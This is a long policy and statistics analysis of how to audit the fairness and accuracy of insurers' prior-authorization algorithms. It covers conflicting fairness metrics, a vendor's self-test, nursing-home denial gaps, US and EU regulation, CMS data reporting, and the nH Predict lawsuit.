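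The 5.57% is correct only if the model's probabilities are right and the risk for each cause applies to this patient. A young patient with a small clot may be in much less danger than the average patient with a clot. The example leaves a good deal of room for error, because even if the model's probability for every serious cause were twice the true value, her risk would still be about 2.8%. All the numbers are hypothetical, so the example shows how the mistake can happen but not how often insurers make it.

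An auditor could measure how often the shortcut changes a decision by running past requests through both calculations, one with all the probabilities and one with only the leading diagnosis. The auditor would count separately the approvals that become refusals and the refusals that become approvals. The auditor would need to know what happened to the patients only to judge which decision was right. The test works only if the first system saved its probabilities, because a diagnosis code doesn't include them.

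## How is fairness tested when the correct decision is uncertain?

A system can make few mistakes overall and still make most of them on one kind of patient. Auditors test for this by comparing groups, such as men and women, or people who live at home and people who live in nursing homes. There are several reasonable ways to compare groups, and they often give conflicting results for the same system. Most also require the auditor to know which decisions were correct, and that is usually in dispute when care is denied.

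### Three measures that conflict

The simplest test is whether a system denies the same share of requests in each group. An auditor can run it without judging whether any individual decision was correct.

A test of equal error rates takes account of who deserved approval. The rate of wrongful denials among patients who meet the coverage criteria should be the same in every group, and so should the rate of wrongful approvals among patients who don't.

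Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a model gives some requests a 70% chance of meeting the criteria, about 70% of those requests in each group should meet them. When the output is only yes or no, the nearest equivalent is that the error rate among denials is the same in every group, as is the error rate among approvals.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests from each of two groups. In both groups, the reviewer denies 5% of the requests that meet the criteria and approves 10% of those that don't.

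| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that meet the criteria | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong denials | 40 | 30 |
| Correct denials | 180 | 360 |
| Denial rate | 22% | 39% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 18.2% | 7.7% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 2.6% | 6.6% |

The error rates are equal, but the reviewer denies far more of Group B's requests, and a denial is more than twice as likely to be wrong in Group A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the two ways of counting mistakes by distinguishing the share of innocent people who are in jail from the share of people in jail who are innocent.

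Forcing the denial rates to match at 39% would mean denying 390 requests in Group A, where only 200 fail the criteria. At least 190 of those denials would be wrong, instead of 40.

Error rates and the share of wrong denials conflict for a reason that fits in one line. If a share *m* of a group meets the criteria, and the reviewer wrongly denies a share *a* of those patients and wrongly approves a share *b* of the rest, then

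**odds that a denial is wrong = m/(1 − m) × a/(1 − b)**

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *m* is not, the odds must differ, unless the reviewer never wrongly denies anyone. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a result of this kind in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists had shown that its error rates were worse for Black defendants, and its defenders replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated.

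Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the same for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose both groups have the same average score *x* among patients who meet the criteria and the same average score *y* among those who don't. If a fraction *m* of a group meets the criteria, calibration makes the group's overall average score *m*, so *mx* + (1 − *m*)*y* = *m*. This can hold for two different values of *m* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. The result applies to both human reviewers and software. Coming close on every measure requires nearly equal values of *m* or nearly perfect prediction.

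*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a system can equalise one of the two error rates and still satisfy part of the calibration test. If the reviewer wrongly approved only 3.75% of Group B's failing requests, the wrong-denial rate would stay at 5% in both groups, and 2.6% of approvals would be wrong in both. An auditor who mainly cares about wrong denials might accept this result, although Group B's denial rate would rise to 41.5%.

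The proofs also assume *m* is fixed, but doctors may respond to a strict reviewer by sending only their strongest requests. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and equal predictive value can coexist when behaviour responds to decisions. But if complying is harder for one group, this works only when the consequences of the decision also differ by group, which many people would also call unfair.

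### When one group's records are thinner

Now suppose that 80% of patients in each group really meet the criteria, but 200 of those in Group B have doctors whose short notes leave out the proof. An auditor who reads the same files will conclude that only 600 of Group B's patients qualify. Every number in the table stays the same, and the reviewer passes the error-rate test.

The reviewer denied 90% of Group B's requests that seemed to fail, so about 180 of those 200 patients went without care they were owed. Adding the 30 wrong denials the auditor found gives 210 wrong denials out of 800, or 26%, compared with 5% in Group A. Of all Group B's denials, 54% were wrong, while the audit put the share at 7.7%. Only the comparison of denial rates, the crudest of the three tests, would have signaled a problem.

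*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that common fairness requirements generally stop working as intended when the data measure one group's characteristics with error. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) offer a practical response: calculate how many hidden cases it would take to overturn a finding. The next table gives this number for Group B, assuming the reviewer denies 90% of the hidden cases.

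| Qualifying patients the audit missed, per 1,000 requests | True rate of wrong denials in Group B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 11.5% |
| 100 | 17.1% |
| 200 | 26.3% |

If 5% of requests had sparse documentation, the wrong-denial rate would more than double. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS, assuming that White defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but that the police caught fewer of them. Under most patterns of missed offences, the tool's true error rates differed more between the groups than its recorded error rates did.

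The calculation shows how fragile a finding is but not how many cases are hidden. To estimate that number, the auditor has to judge a random sample of denials in each group twice, once on the file as sent and once on the full record, and count how often the verdict changes.

### Anterior's test of its own system

Anterior, which sells prior authorization software, published one of the few fairness tests of such software. Its system uses language models and structured rules to compare a patient's documents with an insurer's guideline. It then recommends approval or sends the case to a person, but never recommends denial.

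In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested whether the system made mistakes equally often across groups. They rejected equal approval rates as a goal because guidelines properly differ by age and sex, and some conditions are more common in some groups, so equal rates could require approving care that patients don't need.

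The test used 7,166 real cases under 27 guidelines. Registered nurses had reviewed each case from the same documents, and any disagreement with the nurse was counted as the system's error. The system approved 230 cases that the nurse would have escalated (3.2%) and escalated 203 that the nurse would have approved (2.8%). The company treated a gap of up to 5 percentage points between groups as too small to matter, and required the whole 95% interval for the gap to lie within that limit.

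| Groups compared | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | No meaningful gap |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | No meaningful gap |
| Lower and higher income | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | No meaningful gap |
| Non-White and White | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | Inconclusive |

Type of insurance is a proxy for income here, with Medicaid and marketplace plans indicating lower income. Adjusting for the guideline and one other patient characteristic at a time did not change the first three conclusions, but the intervals for race then extended past 5 points.

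Requiring the interval to fit inside a limit is better than the usual practice of looking for a significant difference and treating its absence as evidence of fairness. But 5 points is a generous limit for a system that errs 6% of the time. With enough cases, a system that made mistakes on 6% of one group and 10% of another would pass.

Selvaraj and colleagues also compare the groups only on total errors, which combine two mistakes that affect patients differently. An unnecessary escalation makes a patient wait, while a false approval usually doesn't hurt the patient. If all the errors for women were unnecessary escalations and all the errors for men were false approvals, the totals could match even though only women waited longer.

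The larger limit is that the company judged its own product by comparing it with nurses it had trained, who applied the insurers' guidelines to the same files. The results therefore show that the software agrees with those nurses about equally often across sex, age and type of insurance. As with models trained on past approvals, software that copied the nurses' mistakes or an overly strict guideline would still score well. Incomplete records would affect both the nurses and the software. The paper also doesn't say whether the nurses could see the software's recommendation, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

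The test also cannot show whether denials are fair. The nurses escalated 57% of the cases for further review, so any denial was made later by someone else. An outside auditor would need to follow those cases to the final decision and have clinicians judge a sample against the coverage rules. The company itself says routine independent audits will be essential.

### Small groups, missing data and unequal appeals

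Anterior's result for race is inconclusive, mainly because the documents didn't mention race in 86.9% of cases. Only 164 patients were recorded as non-White, which at an error rate of 6.7% means 11 errors. By the company's calculation, the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points. Reaching the usual 80% would take roughly two to three times as many non-White patients.

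Combining small groups can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose 30 of the 164 patients belonged to one ethnic group and the software made 6 errors on them, a rate of 20%. Five errors on the other 134 patients would still give a combined rate of 6.7%. But testing the 30 separately would provide little evidence either, because even zero errors in 30 files would be compatible with a true rate of 11%. An auditor can read more files from small groups, weighting the results as in any stratified sample, or combine several months of files. If the interval is still wide, the auditor should report that the group's error rate remains uncertain.

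*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that people usually test for equal error rates across groups that matter socially rather than every conceivable group, because some artificially defined group will always have unequal rates. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results.

Patients whose race appears in their notes may also differ from other patients, for example because they attend hospitals that keep fuller records. An auditor can check whether the error rate differs for patients whose race is missing, and try to fill the gaps from enrolment records or patients' own answers. Guessing race from names or addresses would add more error, which would vary by group.

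Using successful appeals to measure wrong denials creates a similar problem. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials in each of two groups, and 200 patients in each group are wrongly denied. If 100 of the wrongly denied patients in Group A appeal and win, but only 20 in Group B do, 10% of denials will be reversed in Group A and 2% in Group B, so the insurer will seem to treat Group B better.

Groups probably appeal denials at different rates, because appealing takes time, knowledge and often help. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that nearly a third of calls to the group's helpline last year concerned denials, some from people who did not know how to begin an appeal or could not wait for one. Training software on reversed denials would build this difference into its decisions. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent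 Label Noise* (2020) shows that when labels are wrong more often for one group, a model that looks fair on those labels will have unequal true error rates, and that fitting the labels more accurately makes this worse. Auditors can avoid the problem by reviewing a random sample of denials from each group, whether or not they were appealed.

### Why do plans deny nursing home residents more often?

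The largest published gap between groups in this field is by where patients live, not by race or sex. HHS OIG found that in June 2024, Medicare Advantage plans and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11% of requests from everyone else. These are typically long-term residents who need a period of daily nursing or therapy when they return from the hospital. The gap does not show in the overall denial rate of 12% because residents made only a small share of the requests, at most about 7% judging from the rounded figures.

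Lower need could explain some of it. According to LeadingAge, some plans said residents could return to their nursing home and get occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others said some residents were too ill or cognitively impaired to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. Nursing homes also have a reason to request skilled care too often. MedPAC (2025), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that nearly all of them provide both long-term and skilled care, and that their average profit margin in 2023 was 22% on Medicare-covered skilled care but 0.4% overall.

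Plans have a financial motive to favor occasional visits over a skilled stay, because the visits cost them less. The belief that people with dementia can't benefit from therapy may be wrong for the resident whose request is under review, even if it is true of many others.

With the same error rates of 5% and 10%, the reviewer from the earlier example would deny 11% of requests if 93% of them met the criteria, and 40% if 59% did. Lower need could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the reviewer treated everyone the same way. In that case, about 7% of the denials of residents' requests would be wrong. But if 93% of the residents' requests also met the criteria, at least 82% of those denials would be wrong. To tell these explanations apart, clinicians could read 100 randomly chosen denials of residents' requests. A sample that size would easily distinguish 7% from 82%, though the clinicians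 would probably find a share somewhere in between.

The clinicians would have to read the full hospital record, since the file sent to the insurer may understate a resident's need for therapy. They should also check whether the nursing home could provide the cheaper care the insurer intended, and whether the resident then received it. Otherwise, "lower need" may only reflect an assumption that the home could manage the resident's care.

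The auditor could also compare residents with other patients who had the same diagnosis, physical function and memory problems. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend reweighting the data so that groups match on a characteristic that might explain the gap between them, then checking whether the gap remains. The choice of characteristic matters, because if the insurer's own estimate of "rehabilitation potential" is biased against residents, matching on it would hide the bias.

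The inspector general asked CMS to assess the reasons for the gap. CMS did not say whether it agreed.

### Should error rates be equal?

Some researchers think that equal error rates are the wrong goal in health care, even when the auditor knows every correct answer. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that people with similar risk should get similar treatment. If one group has more borderline cases than another, a system that estimates risk accurately and treats similar risks alike will make more mistakes in that group.

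Coots, Linn and colleagues use lung cancer screening as an example in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. They treat a 2% risk of lung cancer as the point where the benefit of a scan begins to outweigh its drawbacks, which include false alarms and invasive follow-up tests.

| Group | Share with risk above 2% | Share of people with cancer missed at 2% | Threshold at which about 15% are missed |
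|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.1% |

Using the thresholds in the last column would equalise the share of cancers missed across groups. But it would also mean scanning Hispanic patients with a 1.2% risk, who on average lose more than they gain, and turning away Black patients with a 2.2% risk, who would benefit. Achieving equality by making some people worse off is called levelling down, and these thresholds would make some patients in every group worse off.

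A statistical gap can also matter less than it seems. In a diabetes example, Coots and colleagues found that a model that omitted race was clearly miscalibrated. Adding race raised the estimated benefit of screening by only 0.2%, because 94% of people got the same recommendation either way and most of the others were close to the screening threshold.

The argument depends on accurate risk estimates for every group, as its proponents acknowledge. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a lender could ignore applicants' incomes, score them only by neighbourhood, and use the calibrated score to refuse creditworthy people in poor areas. An insurer could do the same to nursing home residents. If 40% of residents would benefit from daily therapy, a model that gave each of them a score of 40% would be perfectly calibrated. An insurer that required a score of at least 50% would then refuse therapy to every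 resident, including the 40% who would benefit.

Equalising one error rate across groups can even make a system more accurate when the labels are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that wrongly label many qualifying members of one group as failing. It shows that requiring the model to approve the same share of people labelled as qualifying in each group can recover the best possible decisions. The proof assumes that the labels are not too noisy, that the other group is large, and that the groups are alike in certain ways, so it does not justify equalising error rates in every case.

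Prior authorization also differs from screening because a patient who meets the coverage criteria is owed the care, however narrowly she qualifies, while a patient just under a screening threshold loses little by going without a scan. If a plan wrongly denies 15% of qualifying residents and 5% of other qualifying patients, the residents are three times as likely to lose care they are entitled to, and the greater difficulty of judging their cases doesn't reduce that loss.

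An unequal rate of wrong denials is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not a reason to adjust each group's threshold until the rates match. If residents' files contain too little information, the plan can ask for the therapy assessment before deciding. If the model uses only averages, the plan can add facts about the individual. Either change would reduce wrong denials among residents without denying anyone else.

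## What can regulators, courts and the public see and require?

Most of the tests described so far need files, logs or contracts that companies have little reason to share. Several US bodies have some power over these systems, but none sees everything.

| Power | Who holds it | What it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules for decisions | CMS, the Labor Department, state legislatures | The individual decision, and in some states the algorithm |
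| Publish figures | CMS | Totals, with case-level data planned |
| Demand records | Inspectors general, state insurance regulators, courts | Individual files and sometimes the algorithm |
| Punish | CMS, the Labor Department, state attorneys general, courts | The company, after evidence about its decisions |

### Federal rules for decisions

Medicare Advantage has the clearest federal rules. A plan must consider the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) described both requirements as current in May 2026.

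Both requirements apply to the individual decision, but Mello and colleagues point out that plans don't have to have any process for making sure they comply. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who asks how free a reviewer must be to override the software and how much a plan must reveal about a model's inputs and testing. CMS has answered neither question. The Trump administration also chose not to finalise a 2024 proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI.

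A separate anti-discrimination rule did become final in 2024, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, by May 2025, to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Because this duty concerns inputs, a search for racial bias could miss a tool like the 2019 cost model, which did not use race, though the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to it. A federal court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025, so an auditor should confirm that the duty to check these tools is still in force before relying on it.

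People with employer insurance have less specific protection. Federal law (ERISA) entitles them to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but according to KFF, no guidance explains what that means when software is involved. Most covered workers are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and ERISA would probably override state AI laws for those plans.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews almost no coverage software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded software for certain administrative tasks, including determining eligibility for health benefits, from the definition of a medical device. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice, so a hospital can be using a clinical tool that the FDA has never examined. The difference between coverage software and hospitals' clinical algorithms is therefore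 real but smaller than Oliva suggests when she says the FDA must clear the latter before sale.

### What states have added

Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, reported that nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is one of the broadest. It requires utilization review software to use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must periodically review how well the software performs and let state regulators inspect it.

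Other states have adopted parts of this. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial based on medical necessity. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors and regulators. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system used for utilization review at any time. The power to inspect is more useful to an auditor than the other requirements, because without it a regulator has to rely on the insurer's own claim that it complies with them.

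KFF notes that most of these laws cover decisions about medical necessity but not necessarily administrative ones, such as whether a plan excludes a service. An insurer could exploit this gap by refusing more requests because of missing paperwork and fewer on medical grounds. The same patients might then go without care, while the human-review rule applied to fewer of them. An auditor in these states should count both kinds of refusal.

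Insurance regulators also have powers that predate AI. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under the bulletin, regulators can ask insurers how they or their vendors developed, tested and use a model, and what results it produced. The NAIC has since drafted a questionnaire for examiners, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and planned a trial in a group of states in 2026. It covers how much AI an insurer uses and how the insurer oversees it, with more detailed questions about high-risk systems and their data. An examiner relying only on the answers would learn about policies and models but not whether particular denials were right.

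The federal government wants to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and the administration has since asked Congress to override those it considers "cumbersome". The National Health Law Program, which campaigns for patients, argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order can't override state law by itself. The order could still discourage states from enforcing their laws. As of late May 2026, Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in health care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

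The administration's proposal would keep general state laws against fraud and unfair business practices, so a state could still sue an insurer that misled patients about how it decides claims. But if the state lost its power to inspect the software, it would have a harder time finding out that the insurer had misled anyone.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, along with pricing and risk assessment of individuals for health insurance and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for essential services, including health care. The list doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's decision to refuse a claim. An emergency triage tool would therefore face stricter duties than software that helps a private insurer refuse claims, whereas US states have put more effort into regulating insurers' denials than triage.

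The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. Authorities can demand the documentation and, under some conditions, the source code. The Act therefore regulates the algorithm before anyone uses it, which no US rule on coverage software does. It also gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

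The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, partly because technical standards were late. A European hospital should check which date now applies to its system, especially if the software also counts as a medical device, because such software has a later timetable.

### From published totals to individual cases

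The prior authorization figures that insurers first had to publish in March 2026 are totals. *Payers’ prior authorization denial rates go public*, from Becker's Payer Issues, lists who must publish them: Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and children's health programmes, and insurers on the federal marketplace. Employer plans are exempt, and the figures leave out drugs. Medicare Advantage insurers report by contract, and one contract can cover many plans. CMS provides a template but doesn't require insurers to use it, and only "strongly recommends" that they explain problems with their data.

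*CMS-0057-F* (2026), by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, concluded that the first year of reporting had "revealed limitations". CMS proposed changes to the measures in April 2026 in *New and Revised Prior Authorization Metrics for Non-Drug Items and Services* (2026), and its *Prior Authorization API* still described them as a proposal in September. A House bill, *H.R. 8375*, would require figures for each plan and parent company from 2028, in a form that allows comparison by type of service.

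CMS wrote in response to comments on a new data collection that it had "no data on key elements of service delivery", such as which services require prior authorization or how often plans deny particular services. The new collection should fill much of this gap, because plans will report every coverage decision and appeal separately, four times a year.

*Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025) sets out the fields in a draft specification from CMS. For each request, a plan reports the service, the diagnosis codes, the outcome, the main reason for any denial and whether it applied its own coverage criteria. Dismissals and withdrawals have their own codes, so CMS could see their numbers grow if a plan used them to hide refusals. A case number links each appeal to the original decision. Each record also includes the patient's Medicare number, which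 CMS could use to check whether a patient refused nursing care soon returned to hospital.

Several things that an auditor would want are missing:

- **Software.** Commenters asked CMS to record whether AI was used in the decision. CMS said it would consider this for "future updates".
- **The vendor's name.** A plan reports only whether a "third-party vendor" took part. UnitedHealthcare might answer either way about naviHealth, since both belong to the same parent company, and CMS tells plans to report according to their own interpretation of the instructions.
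- **New evidence.** For appeals of coverage decisions, no field shows whether the plan received documents that the first reviewer had not seen. A reversal would remain as hard to interpret as it is now.
- **Review time.** The decision time is when the plan finished notifying people, so a doctor who signed 50 refusals in a minute might not stand out.

The timetable has also slipped. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Shifts MA Data Collection Initiative to a Voluntary Pilot*, CMS originally made the collection mandatory for all plans but named no start year. In December 2025 it decided to begin with volunteers. Mulcahy estimated that they would submit their first data in late 2026 and expected to extend the collection to all plans in 2027. Researchers may not get the data even then, because CMS has promised only to consider ways of publishing it.

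CMS will also collect the coverage criteria that plans write for themselves. The American Hospital Association's *CMS finalizes Medicare Part C Utilization Management Annual Data Submission requirements* (2025) reports that the yearly submission covers criteria for prior authorization but not criteria used only for reviewing ongoing care. The dispute over nH Predict is largely about ongoing care. CMS dropped a proposed procedure for auditing the criteria because it might duplicate other audits, but the agency may add the criteria to an existing audit later.

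### What a lawsuit can force a company to disclose

In the lawsuit over nH Predict, families have obtained access to material that no public report includes. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused to split the case this way, and in March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) decided what the company had to hand over.

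| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its design goals and its expected benefits | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Projected savings on post-acute care, and related documents on buying naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Performance, pay and discipline records for staff who make post-acute care recommendations | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
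| Records of its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

Most of the left column concerns incentives and workflow, which are the hardest for an outside auditor to see. Some of the records go back to 2017 so that the families can compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it began using the tool.

The court let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because the code wasn't relevant to the remaining claims, which concern the company's promises to its members. The court did not base its decision on trade secrecy. The same code might well be relevant in a case about discrimination or a defective model.

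The families may not need the code. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce claims data for patients in the proposed class. If the data include each forecast and the day coverage ended, an expert could test whether coverage tended to stop on the forecast day.

The case also leaves out rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. The court refused the families' request for documents about them because UnitedHealth gave evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those facilities. On that evidence, the tool can't explain naviHealth's high denial rates there.

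Most of what the families receive may never become public. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company had to produce tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade. The two sides have asked the court to keep some filings sealed (*Joint Motion to Continue Sealing*, 2026). Courts can often protect trade secrets by letting the other side see a document while keeping it from the public. That helps the families, but not a hospital or researcher who wants to know whether the same tool is harming other patients.

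Oliva is more concerned about secrecy outside court. Insurers and their vendors treat coverage algorithms as trade secrets, which she says effectively protects the software from peer review. But outsiders can run a label-choice audit without seeing any code, so trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates, denial logs or the results of a blind chart review than to withhold the code itself.

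### Does access to evidence win cases?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries, from hiring to health care. Among cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). Explanations seemed to make little difference. The four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence they could test all lost.

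Stewart cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and doesn't prove that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases are more likely to win both access and the final judgment.

The way the study classified cases makes the gap even harder to interpret. Stewart coded every case alone and counted borderline cases as partial access if the person could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can make such claims probably tend to have better cases, so this rule would produce some of the gap by itself. At least three of the ten losses without access were disputes with Uber or Lyft that failed because of arbitration agreements, which would have kept them out of court whatever evidence the drivers had.

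Many cases were also unfinished, including 17 of the 28 without access. If all 17 succeeded and every unfinished case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. This outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the 11 finished cases without access.

More usefully, the study distinguishes between two obstacles people face: lacking evidence and lacking a law under which that evidence would matter. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access to evidence and still lost because US law shields platforms from liability. The families suing UnitedHealth met the legal obstacle first, when the judge ruled that Medicare law displaced most of their claims.

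Stewart proposes letting people test a system before going to court. After an unfavourable decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see whether the result changes. A patient's daughter might change "lives alone" to "lives with family" and find that the forecast stay drops from 20 days to 12. The insurer would then have to justify the difference, although the difference would not prove that the forecast was wrong, since help at home can be a good reason for a shorter stay.

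A company could cheat by making the system behave well only during tests. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests and that logs show whether the system treats test cases differently. An insurer might also say that the score didn't matter because a physician made the decision. Stewart replies that the insurer should explain the score's behaviour if it influenced the physician, and otherwise explain why it uses the score at all.

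### Who can punish a wrong denial?

CMS can fine a Medicare Advantage plan, stop it from enrolling members or end its contract. State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, and in some states patients can too. The Labor Department oversees employer plans, and KFF describes the department's recent case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without judging whether each one was medically necessary. The company settled by creating a fund for patients whose claims it had improperly denied. The department could bring the case under the old claims rules, whether or not the automated process counted as AI.

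Private lawsuits are slow. The case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. In May 2026, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of everyone affected. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. The size of the class matters because few people would sue alone over one cheap test.

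Making an insurer pay what it owed does little to deter wrongful refusals. In the earlier example, a plan saved an average of $14,400 for each nursing stay it wrongly refused. If regulators found 5% of those refusals, they would have to fine the plan about $288,000 for each one found to cancel the gain. Better detection would reduce the necessary fine, to $28,800 if regulators found half of them.

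### Can anyone audit a rule that a human must decide?

Texas prohibits automated denials without human oversight, and Arizona and Maryland don't allow AI to be the sole basis for a medical necessity denial. A regulator can easily check that a licensed physician signed each denial, but it is much harder to check that the physician made the decision.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case individually. If this is accurate, a physician decides every denial on medical grounds. But the coordinators use nH Predict, and former staff say managers expected them to keep stays close to its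 forecasts. The forecasts could therefore influence which cases reach a physician, and an audit of the physicians' signatures would miss this.

An auditor can start by comparing the number of cases with the physician hours available. If 122 physicians each spent 1,800 hours a year on reviews, they could give 30 minutes each to about 439,000 cases. If they handled three times as many, the average review could last at most ten minutes. The auditor can then check logs for how long each file was open and which pages the physician viewed. But a regulator that set a minimum time would create another proxy, which a physician could satisfy by leaving the file open without reading it.

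Experiments are harder to game. An auditor could randomly divide 1,000 closed cases between physicians who see the software's summary and recommendation and physicians who see only the original record. If the first group denied 60% of its cases and the second 45%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 9 to 21 percentage points, so the software would clearly be influencing the physicians. Clinicians could then review a sample of decisions from both groups to learn whether the software makes physicians more accurate or merely stricter.

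The auditor could also plant mistakes. In each of 50 test files, the summary would leave out a therapist's note that proves the patient qualifies, while the full record would still contain it. Physicians who read the records should approve most of these requests. If they denied 45 of the 50, their review would barely protect patients from errors in the summary. The test files would have to look like ordinary work, or the physicians would take extra care.

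So only someone with access to the reviewers and their screens can audit a human-review rule. None of the state requirements that KFF summarises includes tests of this kind. California and Texas regulators may be able to use their inspection powers to request the logs, if the insurer has kept them.

### Faster approvals and stronger safeguards

Insurers' best argument for automation is that most requests deserve approval. According to Stanford Health Policy, Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023. A patient whose request clearly qualifies gains nothing by waiting for a person to read it, and Mello and colleagues agree that software should approve such requests.

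Automatic approval could also improve the remaining reviews. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests, of which 930 qualify, and software correctly approves 700 of them. The same staff could then spend more than three times as long on each of the other 300. If the insurer cut its review staff by 70%, those 300 requests would get no more attention than before. Reviewers' expectations might also change, because 23% of the requests they see would fail the criteria, up from 7%.

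It is hard to say which of these is happening. Michelle Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being "wrongfully vilified" but haven't shared the information that would support their claims. Insurers could answer much of the criticism by publishing review times from before and after automation and the results of blind re-reviews of their denials. In a survey that the National Health Law Program cites, about 8–12% of plans said they use AI to support denials.

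Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. They also want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they used them and what results the tools produced. Removing the summary would prevent it from steering the reviewer, but software can also find evidence for approval that a hurried person would miss. The experiment with two groups of physicians could show which effect is larger before a regulator bans summaries. The case for disclosure is stronger, because it would help regulators whatever the result of the experiment.

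Oliva wants coverage software to be reviewed for safety before use and monitored afterward, as some medical devices are. The FDA could reinterpret a product's "intended use" to include controlling access to treatment, or Congress could change the law. Changing the law looks safer, given the 2016 exclusion for administrative software. A review before use could catch a badly chosen label or a model that fails for patients with dementia. No US regulator is currently required to check coverage software for either problem.

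But nH Predict might pass such a review as a reasonable forecast of average stays, and the problems would start when managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of that forecast. A fixed rule like Cigna's PxDx might not count as AI. Monitoring would therefore have to cover staff targets and final decisions as well as the model. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer has adopted 1,000 AI tools, so a regulator would also have to choose which ones to examine first. They suggest giving the most scrutiny to tools that could wrongly mark a request as unfit for approval, which seems right because those errors harm patients and insurers have the least reason to look for them.
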